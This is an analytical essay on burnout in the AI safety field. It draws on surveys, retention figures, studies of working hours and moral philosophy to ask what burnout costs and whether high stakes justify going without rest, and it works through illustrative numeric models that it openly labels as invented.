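The move, the applications and the deadline are demands, so the model predicts that Ines will be tired. If the programme guaranteed her another six months, she would have less to do in week nine and would probably sleep better. But she might still stop caring about the project, because nobody is reading her work. Weekly feedback would do more to prevent that, even if she stayed tired.

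Ines's beliefs are harder to classify. Her fear of extinction seems to be a demand, since it takes effort to put it out of her mind while she works, and her sense that the work matters seems to be a resource. We can't tell from the model which is stronger, so someone can use it without taking a side in the argument about what causes burnout.

In a more detailed checklist, Maslach and Leiter trace burnout to lasting mismatches between a person and their job in six areas of working life.

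| Area | Ines's fellowship |
|---|---|
| Workload | She has a full-time project, and applications on top of it from week six |
| Control | She chooses her experiments but has no say in whether the project continues |
| Reward | The stipend is fine, but nobody tells her whether the work is any good |
| Community | She likes the people in her office, and they are applying for the same places |
| Fairness | She can't tell how the next panel will choose between them |
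| Values | She picks a question she can finish in four months over one she thinks is important |

The fairness row may deserve more attention than it gets. In *Early Predictors of Job Burnout and Engagement* (2008), Leiter and Maslach followed 466 employees for a year. Some began with just one early sign of burnout, either exhaustion or cynicism. Of these, the employees who thought their workplace was unfair tended to move towards burnout, and the rest tended to recover. A programme that explained its selection criteria might therefore help Ines somewhat, even if her chances of selection stayed the same.

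Ines's opinions about AI matter directly only in the last row, and even there the length of the grant causes the trouble. A postdoc in marine biology could have nearly the same table. But I made Ines up to have these problems, and a real fellow may have an excellent mentor and a guaranteed extension. Bianchi and Schonfeld also cite a finding that job stressors had only small effects on later burnout across 48 studies. Either conditions matter less than the checklist suggests, or their effects depend heavily on who is in the job.

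### Lilian Weng's departure

People with money and senior positions wear out too, so short contracts and absent mentors can't be the only ordinary working conditions that matter. Lilian Weng led work on safety systems at OpenAI before she co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a commercial AI company, with Mira Murati. She left Thinking Machines at the end of July 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that she said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position.

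Weng wrote in her departure note that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, which relays Business Insider's account. She blamed "consistent stress and workload" and did not name a diagnosis. She had tried to rest while colleagues rushed to release the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but felt guilty about resting.

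That guilt is very like what effective altruists describe, but it arose in a start-up with a product to ship. She may have felt, as people do in many jobs, that she was letting down a small team that was working very hard. But people at commercial AI companies also often think they are changing the course of history. Axios notes that many in the field believe their work could reshape the world economy. So her case shows that the pace of a commercial company can wear someone down, but beliefs about the stakes may also have played a part.

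Within days, reports said that Weng was going back to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. The Next Web found this ironic, because the new work is at the centre of the race she had just stepped back from. Her choice looks more sensible under the job demands-resources model. A co-founder has to worry about hiring, money, releases and colleagues who leave, and by May, 13 of the company's 42 founding members had gone. A researcher at a large company can work on an equally important subject with far fewer things to worry about, though Weng's new job may not be like that.

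Other departures are weaker evidence. Fidji Simo, who ran the deployment side of OpenAI, took medical leave in April 2026 because of a relapse of a chronic condition that affects heart rate and circulation. The job may not have caused the relapse, but Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that she told staff she had put off medical tests and new treatments throughout her time there to concentrate on the work. Neither a manager nor a doctor can easily help someone who puts off care in this way.

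### When people would do the work anyway

So far, ideals and working conditions have looked like competing explanations. Research on callings suggests that they make each other worse.

In *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson studied zookeepers, a well-chosen occupation because most keepers had college degrees, the pay was poor, and much of the work was cleaning up after animals. They interviewed keepers and then surveyed others from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who felt they were born to look after animals found their work more meaningful and important. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty, and more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it.

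This weakens a keeper's bargaining position. A manager who knows that she won't abandon the animals can refuse her a raise or ask her to come in on Sunday, because she can't credibly threaten to leave. The survey measured what keepers were willing to give up, not how many zoos took advantage of that. Keepers with a calling also held their zoo to a higher standard, so a manager who takes advantage of them may end up with a very angry workforce.

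Other people's attitudes add to the problem. *Understanding Contemporary Forms of Exploitation* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies with more than 2,400 participants. In a typical study, participants read about a worker whose boss asked for something unreasonable, such as unpaid extra hours, time away from family or a demeaning task outside the job. They judged the request more legitimate if the worker was passionate about the job. Two beliefs helped explain this: that a passionate worker would have volunteered anyway, and that the work was its own reward.

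The effect also worked in reverse: participants who read about someone being treated badly tended to infer that the person loved the work. An outsider who sees a fellow answering messages at midnight might therefore admire her commitment and not ask whether the people messaging her expect too much.

Most participants were judging strangers from short descriptions, and a director who sees a colleague cry in a meeting may react differently. Still, both beliefs come naturally in AI safety. A funder may feel that a four-month grant is generous to someone who would read about deception in language models for free. The funder may be right that she would, but she would still have to pay rent after the grant ended.

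If ideals and conditions combine in this way, it is a mistake to ask what percentage of burnout is due to each. Suppose we score strain from 0 to 10, with these invented values:

| | Secure, well-managed job | Insecure, badly managed job |
|---|---|---|
| Sees it as a job | 2 | 4 |
| Feels a calling | 3 | 8 |

Ines feels a calling and has the bad job, so her strain score is 8, which is 6 points higher than that of someone with neither problem. A better job would lower her score to 3, removing 5 of those 6 points. Seeing her work as just a job would lower it to 4, removing 4 of them. So one person could truthfully attribute five sixths of her extra strain to working conditions, and another could truthfully attribute two thirds of it to her ideals.

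With these numbers, the comparison that Hazell's readers were arguing about would also be misleading. An organisation would find that callings do little harm if it surveyed only its permanent staff, and a great deal if it surveyed only fellows. A useful survey would have to cover each person's contract, manager and beliefs. Until someone runs one, improving people's jobs is the more practical thing to try, since a funder can lengthen a grant from four months to twelve, whereas few people in the field would want Ines to stop caring whether the work succeeds.

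## What does burnout cost the field in people and in work?

Some people leave the AI safety field because of burnout. Others stay but get less done or make worse decisions because they are exhausted, and burnout may also deter some capable people from joining. There are rough figures on how many people leave, but most don't include their reasons, and there is one very rough estimate of the work lost by those who stay. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of burnout on decisions or recruitment in AI safety.

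### Thinking about leaving

In Greenberg's survey, 45 percent of respondents said they had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological difficulty of the work. This figure is a poor guide to how many will leave. For some respondents, cutting back might have meant no longer answering messages on Sundays. Someone who had one terrible month three years ago could also give the same answer as someone about to resign. And the team surveyed people who work on these problems, so most of those who had considered leaving had stayed, at least so far.

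Leaving is also much harder than thinking about it. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes students who treated running a campus AI safety group as a full-time job and did the bare minimum to stay enrolled. Others dropped out, left stable careers or moved across the country. Someone who has done that may have no old job to go back to, and most of her friends may work in the field. She could think about leaving every week for years without doing it, while someone else might never think about it until she can't get out of bed.

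### How many people leave

To find out how many people burnout drives away, researchers would have to follow a group of AI safety workers for several years and ask those who left why. The closest available data are on former MATS fellows. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 fellows have taken part over four years, and about 80 percent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, so roughly a fifth do something else.

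Retention figures from surveys depend heavily on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on 72 replies, from 46 percent of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of those who replied, 78 percent were working on alignment, either in a job or internship or independently. If none of the other alumni were still doing so, the true share would be 0.46 × 0.78, or about 36 percent. If all of them were, it would be 90 percent. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in its questionnaires, so the true share was probably below 78 percent. MATS makes the same point about a survey of alumni from 2025, which drew 123 replies, and treats the results as an upper bound.

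People who stay in the field can also differ widely in how involved they are. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that of the 18 people MATS followed after one cohort's extension, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing some safety-related work. Someone who reads papers at weekends and someone who runs a research team could both count as retained.

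Members of Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, pledge to donate part of their income. In 2014 it found that 5.8 percent of them stopped donating each year, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*. At that rate, about 74 percent would still be donating after five years. But giving money is less tiring than doing research, so we may learn little about researchers from this rate.

*More empirical data on value drift* concludes that highly engaged effective altruists drop out less often than earlier estimates suggested. It counts people as dropouts only if they stop both engaging with the community and working on anything the community considers high-impact. A burned-out alignment researcher who takes a job at a bank but still goes to EA meetups wouldn't count, even though AI safety has lost her work.

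None of these figures shows why people left. West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, asked about 20 people who knew a lot about retention, mostly organisers of local groups, why others had left. Five named burnout or mental health. Others named being unable to contribute, fitting in badly, conflict with other members, and events such as moving or having a child. These answers don't show what share of departures burnout causes, because several respondents said that people rarely leave for a single reason. The answers are also second-hand, and an organiser who hears that someone left because of a new baby may not know that she had already been exhausted for a year.

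### What a departure costs

How much work the field loses when someone burns out and leaves depends on who replaces them. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers, so if a new fellow leaves, someone nearly as good may be available to replace her. Suppose she would have worked another four years, and her replacement starts immediately but gets 80 percent as much done. The field then loses 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 years of her work instead of four.

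An experienced research manager is harder to replace. If finding someone takes a year, and the new manager is again 80 percent as productive, the loss is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 years, twice as much, not counting the effect on junior researchers who spend the year without supervision. The therapists who spoke to Rodriguez see burnout more often in people who have been doing the work for longer, so burnout may be removing the people who are hardest to replace.

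The same reasoning applies to people who never join. If stories of 70-hour weeks put off a recent graduate, that may make little difference to a programme that rejects about 95 percent of applicants. It matters more if the stories put off a fifty-year-old hospital safety manager who has two children and could have run a team. There is hardly any evidence about this. One person who replied to Hazell was looking for a way into the field and already wondering how to set limits with colleagues and still seem committed. But this person still wanted to join, and people the culture has put off probably aren't reading the forum.

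A useful survey would cover experienced people who seriously considered AI safety and chose something else, with questions about pay, location and doubts about the risk as well as working culture. Some might say the culture hardly affected their decision. It may even attract some people who want a demanding cause.

### Leaving over conscience

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he cited concerns about safety rather than the pressure of the work. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. He accused them of "gambling with our lives".

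Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before he would have earned any of his shares in the company, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so, a concern that a long holiday would not have addressed.

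His departure also took nobody off a safety team. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. People who share his fears might even count his departure as a gain, because a company they consider reckless lost a researcher and his warning reached more than 100 million people.

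Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is harder to classify as burnout. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, and NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* (2026) notes that he mentioned neither burnout nor a new job. That is weak evidence that he wasn't exhausted, since people often leave exhaustion out of a public letter, though Lilian Weng did write about her health when she left Thinking Machines.

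Moral conflict can itself cause strain. One man cut his ties with the EA and rationalist communities because he had come to think that most of their members were after money and power. He wrote that afterwards his shoulders were less tense and his hands no longer shook. An exit form that treated burnout and disagreement as separate reasons would describe his case poorly. It would be more useful to ask leavers whether they would have stayed with a lighter workload, and whether they would have stayed if the organisation had behaved differently.

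### The work that people don't get done

Fifty-two percent of Greenberg's respondents said their psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity. These self-assessments may be unreliable, since guilt and imposter syndrome are common in the group. A researcher who feels that no amount of work is enough may report a loss that her manager can't see. Another may be proud of working until midnight and not notice that she spends the next morning fixing her mistakes.

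Hazell asked Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to estimate how much productivity the AI safety field loses to mental health problems. The model estimated 6 to 7 percent of total output, with an 80 percent interval of roughly 3 to 13 percent. Hazell said he had only skimmed its reasoning and that the conclusion seemed fairly reasonable, though he would guess the real loss was larger.

Applied to the estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff, the middle of that range gives

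1,100 × 0.065 ≈ 72 person-years of work a year,

with a range from 33 to 143. That is as if 72 people came to the office every day for a year and produced nothing.

A total loss of 6.5 percent is at least compatible with the survey. If the 52 percent who reported a moderate loss or worse account for all of it, each of them loses an average of 0.065 / 0.52, or 12.5 percent. That is an hour of an eight-hour day, and it falls within the four to eight hours a week that Rethink Wellbeing suggests its group therapy programmes can give back. But nobody asked respondents how many hours they meant by "moderately", so their answers fit the whole interval, from 3 percent if they meant about 6 percent of their output to 13 percent if they meant 25 percent.

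The result also depends on how typical the respondents were. If only a fifth of the people invited replied, and the rest were half as likely to be affected, as in the earlier burnout example, the loss would be roughly 43 person-years instead of 72. But if the field has 4,000 workers, which is possible given 80,000 Hours' doubts about the count, a 6.5 percent loss would be 260 person-years.

The most important assumption is probably the comparison. The estimate seems to compare the present field with one in which nobody has any mental health problems, but some of these people would be depressed or anxious in another field too. A funder deciding what to spend needs to know how much of the estimated 72 person-years a particular measure could recover. If a programme reached a third of the people affected and removed a third of their loss, it would recover a ninth of the total, or about 8 person-years,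 which could still be well worth paying for.

### What longer hours produce

People who are behind usually try to catch up by working longer. The best-known evidence on whether this works comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records that government investigators collected, mostly in 1916. They contain 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers, with hours ranging from 24 to 72.5 a week. The largest group was about 100 women who shaped parts for shell fuzes. The factories kept good records of output because they paid most of the workers by the piece.

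Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced hardly more in 70 hours than in 56. Working without a day off also reduced output. For the same number of weekly hours, it was about 10 percent lower when people worked on Sunday. Pencavel's estimates imply that workers produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days, despite working 22 fewer hours a week.

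Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* puts this as an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a 1 percent change in hours. Below 49 hours it was about 1, and above 49 it was 0.172. For a worker who goes from 50 hours to 60, output is multiplied by

(60/50)^0.172 ≈ 1.03,

so 20 percent more hours give about 3 percent more shell parts. The estimate for long weeks is uncertain enough that the true gain might be zero.

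These figures may understate the harm. Workers who fell ill from long hours were off sick, so the records mostly describe people who could tolerate long hours. Some may also have pushed through their tiredness because of the war. Pencavel (2016) argues in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* that people who don't get enough time to recover from a long week do worse work the following week as well, which an analysis of one week at a time would miss.

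The threshold doesn't appear in every group of workers, though. Pencavel also had records of 43 women who cut shell forgings, and their output rose steadily with hours throughout the observed range, although most of them worked 45 hours or less. Soon also describes a study of a modern call centre by Collewet and Sauermann (2017), who found no threshold. On days when an agent worked 1 percent longer, she handled about 0.9 percent more calls. Neither study assigned people's hours at random, so something else, such as demand, may have affected both hours and output.

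A closer comparison for research is a Japanese architectural design firm whose overtime fell after the 2008 financial crisis. In an account published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Shangguan and colleagues (2021) estimate that this reduction raised the productivity of the firm's design teams by 7.6 percent. Overtime did the most damage when the person working it already put the most time into a project, and long hours for key members were associated with more design defects.

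Some of the gain came from staffing rather than rest. With less work to do, the firm formed smaller teams, and its most capable people did more of each job. The 7.6 percent is a gain per hour, measured as the contract price divided by the team's hours. A research group that became that much more productive per hour but cut its hours by more than about 7 percent would still get less done in total.

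Physical tiredness should limit a researcher less than it did the munitions workers who lifted 140-pound shells. But she also can't count her output at the end of the week. She may have her best idea on a walk, which nobody records as work, or spend sixty hours running an experiment that can't answer her question. It would therefore be a mistake to tell researchers to stop at 49 hours, but they can still learn from the munitions workers that total output can level off while people work longer and feel they are achieving more.

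### When more hours mean less

Greenberg (2016), in *10 productivity tips from ClearerThinking founder Spencer Greenberg*, offers a simple equation for this. In the version he gave 80,000 Hours ten years later, the value a person produces is

value = time × efficiency × importance.

Efficiency is output per hour, and importance is how much each piece of output matters by the person's own standards. Because the three factors are multiplied together, a 20 percent gain in any one of them raises the total by 20 percent, and the total is zero if any one of them is zero.

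The equation is true by definition, so it can't tell anyone what will happen to efficiency when she works longer. It does tell her how much she can afford to lose. Suppose Hanna goes from 45 hours a week to 60, a gain of a third. Her total falls if efficiency and importance together drop by more than 1 − 45/60, which is 25 percent. Imagine that she works 15 percent less efficiently because she is tired, and that the things she works on are 15 percent less important because she no longer stops to choose between them. Then her 60 hours are worth

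60 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 43

of her old hours, slightly less than the 45 she started with. Either loss alone would have left her ahead.

Bad judgement does more damage when the decision is more important. A munitions worker made whatever part the factory needed, so long hours could only affect how many she made, but a research director decides which question six people will spend the next year on. If her efficiency declined as it did in the munitions factories, going from 50 hours to 60 would raise her output by only 3 percent, and a slightly worse choice of project would cancel that out. However, there is little evidence that tired researchers choose worse projects. The closest evidence here is the architects' design defects, and a defect may be a slip in a drawing rather than a bad decision about what to build.

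Extra hours can also make the work more important. A safety test that Hanna finishes the day before a company releases a model may be worth far more than the same test a week later, so by this equation a shorter week isn't always better. Still, Greenberg thinks adding hours is often the worst option for people who are already productive, though he admitted to Rodriguez that he still tends to do it.

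### If the same belief causes the strain and the effort

One reader objected to Hazell's estimate, arguing that strain and effort have a common cause. The belief that AI could go catastrophically wrong and that too few people are working on it leads people to change careers and work very hard, and it also makes them anxious. If so, counting the anxiety as a harm without counting the work that came with it would be misleading, and an intervention that reduced one might reduce the other. The reader still thought the problem was serious and agreed with most of Hazell's proposals.

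The strength of the objection depends on how the strain goes away. Suppose Hanna works 50 hours a week because of what she believes about AI, but bad sleep and worry reduce her efficiency by 12 percent. She then produces the equivalent of 44 fully productive hours (50 × 0.88). If she stops worrying because she no longer cares much about AI, and works only 40 hours, she produces 40. If she cares as much as ever but a doctor treats her insomnia, she produces 50. The objection is therefore a good reason not to try to persuade her that the stakes are low, but only a weak reason not to help her sleep.

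Some people will be in between. Rodriguez told Greenberg that fear and guilt seemed to be what would make her work as hard as she wanted to. Someone who depends on fear in this way might do less for a while after losing it. But in the studies that Pollack and colleagues combined, people with an obsessive passion for their work put in longer hours without reliably performing better. If that also holds in AI safety, some of the effort the objection is meant to protect isn't producing much.

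A common cause would also make the harm harder to detect. Suppose a survey found that anxious researchers produce as much as calm ones. Anxiety could still be reducing their output if they also care more and work longer, because the extra hours may make up for the loss. To detect that loss, the survey would have to compare people who care equally about the work, or follow the same people as their anxiety rises and falls.

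## Do high stakes and short timelines justify going without rest?

Hanna, who cancelled her trip to Portugal, could accept that exhausted people do worse work and still think she has no right to an evening off. Even tired, she can probably do something useful between eight and eleven, and if humanity's survival is at stake, that seems better than watching a film. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether morality can demand this much, mostly in discussing famine.

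### Why no hour off seems justified

Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* about nine million refugees from East Bengal. He argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, regardless of how far away the victims are or how many other people could help. Even if £5 from everyone would be enough, he says, each person may owe more than £5 when others don't give. By the same reasoning, Hanna can't justify going home by saying that a few thousand more researchers would make her evening work unnecessary, because those researchers haven't joined the field.

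Singer accepts the implication that, as things are, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. He grants that people who wear themselves out become less effective, but thinks the conclusion still holds after allowing for that.

The argument becomes even more demanding with extinction in place of famine. Suppose 4,000 people work on AI safety for 2,000 hours a year each, for six years. That is 48 million hours. If together they lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the average hour lowers it by

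0.01 / 48,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about two in ten billion. With eight billion people alive, an hour of work then saves about 1.7 lives in expectation, which means the number of lives multiplied by the chance of saving them. Hanna's three hours after dinner would save five people, and no film is as important as that.

The estimate could be far too high without changing the answer. Suppose everyone alive would otherwise live another 40 years, and an hour of Hanna's leisure is worth as much as an hour of anyone's life. An hour of leisure then outweighs an hour of work only if the work has less than about a one in 2.8 quadrillion chance of preventing extinction. Nobody can show that the chance is that low. The same calculation then applies to her next hour. *Escaping the anxiety trap* compares the goal of doing as much as you can to the pursuit of infinity, because what remains at the end of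 the day looks as large as it did in the morning.

Some people do treat high stakes as a reason to keep working, even when the risk seems small. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would turn out fine by default. Whenever he told people, they replied that he surely couldn't be more than 99 percent sure, and asked whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the other 1 percent. The post agrees that 1 percent of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has just become arguably a hundred times less important. At the very least, another problem might now be a better use of the researcher's evening.

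The 1.7 lives are also an average over all hours, and Hanna's eleventh hour of the day isn't an average hour. She may also overrate her own importance. Luisa Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that some of her guilt came from feeling special, as if she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. Rodriguez thought that a few extra hours this week would not really decide whether things go well. Greenberg, who also likes to feel special, imagined three people knocking each other over to be the one who saves the drowning child.

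These points reduce the number, but it was so large that they can't reduce it enough. It may be better to challenge the principle itself. Singer also offers a weaker version, on which we must prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Muddy clothes are not morally significant, but sleep, friendship and time with one's children plausibly are. The case for going without rest therefore depends on the stronger principle, since the weaker one requires Hanna to give up her new coat but allows her to keep many of her evenings.

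### Rest as maintenance

The most popular reply in the field is that rest improves the work. Greenberg pointed out that an Olympic athlete who cares only about winning still takes days off, because training at full intensity every day leads to injuries. Many of his survey respondents similarly advised newcomers that working sustainably matters even to someone who cares only about being effective.

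This is often true, and it may be the only argument a very driven person will listen to. But it only justifies rest that adds at least as much work as it takes away. Suppose a week in Portugal would make Hanna 5 percent more productive for the ten weeks after it. She would gain half a week's work but lose a full week, so by this reasoning she should stay in Berkeley.

Allowing rest only because it makes people more useful also spoils some of that rest. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) imagines a utilitarian, someone who thinks we should always produce the most happiness overall, who gives himself a small, carefully monitored amount of time for his own interests because it makes him more useful. He is ready to drop them as soon as they stop helping. Wolf thinks only "weak and somewhat peculiar" passions can survive on those terms. Someone who loves growing roses because they are beautiful isn't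 ready to exchange them for anything else that produces as much happiness. Alterman was in much the same position as Wolf's utilitarian when dancing by the lake and wondering how to make the dancing useful.

Having to justify everything by its benefit to the world also invites self-deception. Greenberg thinks it puts people under tremendous pressure to invent benefits. Hanna, for example, wants to have dinner with her friends, so she tells herself that it is networking. Other people make the opposite mistake. Rodriguez has noticed that some members of the community distrust the word "sustainability" because it sounds like an excuse for self-indulgence. She thinks they are too suspicious, since a holiday can be both pleasant and useful. A person who feels guilty will probably underestimate how much rest she needs, and she is unlikely to notice the mistake because researchers can't easily measure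 their own output.

Elias Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, gives a better reason of this kind, which applies even to people who never tire. He points out that AI safety work can do harm. A badly written law can make matters worse, activists can turn people against their cause, and safety research can speed up AI development. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who puts the odds that his actions do good rather than harm at worse than 51 to 49. Schmied argues that people who push very hard towards a goal distort the evidence to justify it and are less able to notice that they are wrong.

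If an hour of work is almost as likely to do harm as good, slightly better judgement can be worth more than many extra hours. Suppose Hanna works 60 hours a week, and each hour has a 51 percent chance of helping and a 49 percent chance of doing equal harm. Her expected contribution is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 net helpful hours. If working 45 hours a week left her clear-headed enough to shift those chances to 52 and 48 percent, she would contribute 45 × 0.04 = 1.8 hours, or 50 percent more.

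That improvement is invented, and Schmied doesn't measure how far effort distorts anyone's judgement. One reader replied that only the group's judgement matters, as in a court, where both lawyers argue for a conclusion they were given in advance and the better argument can still win. Schmied doubted that this would work for AI safety, because nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the distant future. He also suspected that the most influential people often work the hardest, which would make their distorted judgement more dangerous.

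### Good reasons that aren't moral reasons

Schmied's argument still allows only as much rest as the cause needs. Wolf rejects that limit. By a moral saint she means a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and she is glad that neither she nor the people she loves are saints. Her Loving Saint finds all his happiness in helping others, while her Rational Saint wants what the rest of us want but denies it to himself. Neither has time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve his backhand. Wolf wonders whether a Loving Saint who cheerfully gives up a fishing trip could have loved fishing much. She suspects that the Rational Saint has a pathological fear of damnation or hates himself.

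Wolf concedes that the happiness a more rounded life would add is "pathetically small" compared with what a devoted person could do for the sick and the starving, and she thinks it absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better than Katharine Hepburn. But she thinks it can be just as rational, and just as good, to model oneself on Hepburn. If Wolf is right, Hanna might be a morally better person if she worked tonight, but it wouldn't follow that she should.

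Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that Wolf misdescribes saints. Adams says real saints were rarely dull, fascinated almost everyone who met them, and knew joys that nobody else can know. This seems right about some people in AI safety, who find the work thrilling and hardly notice when they work weekends. It doesn't help a researcher who would love to play the oboe and thinks she isn't allowed to.

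Hanna still has to weigh the oboe against 1.7 lives an hour. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that each person may count her own interests for more than other people's, by some multiple *M*. Hanna may then decline a sacrifice whenever

loss to others ≤ *M* × cost to her.

This works well for ordinary demands. If *M* is 100, she can keep an hour for herself unless other people would gain more than 100 hours from it. But 1.7 lives of 40 years each come to about 600,000 hours, so she would need an *M* of about 600,000 to keep her evening. With an *M* that large, it would also be permissible for her to let a small child drown to save herself little more than an hour.

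A fixed limit on how much work morality can require, say 40 hours a week, would let Hanna go home whatever the stakes. But anyone defending that limit has to explain why it shouldn't change when the forty-first hour would save a life, which is the question she started with.

### Doing good without calculating

Perhaps Hanna would do more good if she stopped calculating how much good each evening does. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) defends consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, against the charge that it defeats itself by estranging people from their friends and projects. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes his "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone who is committed to leading the life with the best results but isn't especially concerned to think in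 terms of results. Such a person might see her friends every Friday because she likes them, and do more good over the years than someone who asks each week whether seeing friends is the best use of the evening.

This improves on treating rest as maintenance, because Hanna gets to enjoy the evening. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, don't think it goes far enough. In their view, the conditions on which a person would continue a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Hanna may never think about impact over dinner, but if she would drop her friends on learning that they made her less useful, they might reasonably feel that she isn't much of a friend.

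High stakes make this worse because they keep giving her reasons to ask whether Fridays are still for the best. She can ask whenever a company releases a stronger model, and someone in constant alarm will ask most weeks. If the answer were ever no, Railton's agent would have to try to become someone who doesn't need Fridays.

### More than one goal

Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism suggests a simpler answer in her essay *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019). If she gives money to a friend's fundraiser for a sick relative, she does it to support the friend and doesn't have to pretend that it is the most effective charity. She applies cost-effectiveness to the part of her life that she has set aside for improving the world, and other standards to the rest. With this approach, people don't need to justify dinner as networking. It doesn't settle how big each part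 should be, which Singer would consider the whole question.

Greenberg's philosophy, valuism, is an attempt to answer this question. *Valuism* (Greenberg and Ace, 2023) presents it as a way to decide what to do amid conflicting advice. A person works out her intrinsic values, the things she cares about for their own sake, and then tries to get more of them. If she values her car only because it takes her places, the car isn't an intrinsic value.

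In a later essay in the series, Greenberg and Ace argue that nobody values only the total of happiness minus suffering. They ask self-described utilitarians whether they would let someone they love suffer terribly for a 1 percent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. Accepting would spare 1.01 people in expectation while letting one suffer, so it would slightly reduce expected suffering, but hardly anyone would accept. They add that people who deny their other values tend to burn out, and cite Alterman's story and a theory very close to Strohl's.

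When values conflict, Greenberg changes the details of a case until the answer is obvious, then works back towards the real case, rather than looking for a formula. Hanna would miss her sister's wedding to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe but not to tidy up a spreadsheet, and her actual deadline lies somewhere in between. Greenberg also thinks the weight of each value can change. Someone who has neglected her friends for a year will feel the value of friendship more strongly, so the right balance for her this month may include more dinners with them than usual.

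Rodriguez raised the main objection with Greenberg, which is that describing how much she values things doesn't tell her how much she ought to value them. Greenberg replied that "should" means nothing to him without a goal, as in "you should use a hammer if you want to drive in a nail", though he acknowledged that many philosophers disagree. Greenberg and Ace go further and say that, in most cases, it is incoherent to reject objective moral truth and still claim that only total happiness matters. A commenter with a background in philosophy answered that the academic literature contains good replies to this claim.

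So valuism won't move someone who, like Singer, thinks we ought to prevent great suffering whether or not we want to. It should appeal to people who don't believe in objective moral truth, a group that included more than half of the effective altruists who answered a Twitter poll of Greenberg's. Even they may find it demanding. If Hanna looks honestly at what she values and finds that she cares far more about preventing extinction than about anything else, she will still work most evenings, but she won't need to invent an excuse for taking the others off.

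Rodriguez decided to have a child, and described having to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80 hours a week and believed a good person would do so.

### When a sprint pays

Short timelines lead to a different argument. Hanna might agree that hardly anyone can work 70 hours a week for a decade, but say she doesn't expect to have a decade.

Suppose a steady worker produces 1 unit of work a year. A sprinter produces 1.3 units a year for a year and a half, then wears out and produces 0.7 a year from then on. Only work finished before a deadline counts, because after it either humanity has lost control of AI or the danger has passed. These invented figures give the following totals.

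| Deadline | Steady worker | Sprinter | Sprinter who quits after the sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 years | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| 3 years | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.95 |
| 8 years | 8.00 | 6.50 | 1.95 |

To find the break-even deadline in general, let the sprint last *b* years at a rate of *s*, and let *r* be the rate afterwards. By a deadline *T* that falls after the sprint, the sprinter has produced *bs* + *r*(*T* − *b*) and the steady worker has produced *T*. The two are equal when

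*T* = *b*(*s* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) = 1.5 × (1.3 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 3 years.

The sprinter builds a lead of 0.45 units in the first year and a half, then loses 0.3 units a year, so the lead lasts another year and a half. If she quits the field after the sprint, *r* is zero, and the break-even deadline falls to *bs* = 1.95 years.

Nobody knows when the deadline is. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it comes in two years and an 80 percent chance that it comes in eight. The steady worker's expected output is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 units, and the sprinter's is 0.2 × 2.3 + 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.66. Sprinting produces only 0.3 units more if the deadline comes in two years, but 1.5 fewer if it comes in eight.

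Any one of these changes would be enough to put the sprinter ahead:

- the chance of the two-year deadline is above 83 percent;
- work in the first year and a half is worth more than about 3.5 times as much as later work;
- she recovers completely within about 21 months of the end of the sprint;
- she produces more than about 2.06 units a year during the sprint, which is over twice the steady worker's output.

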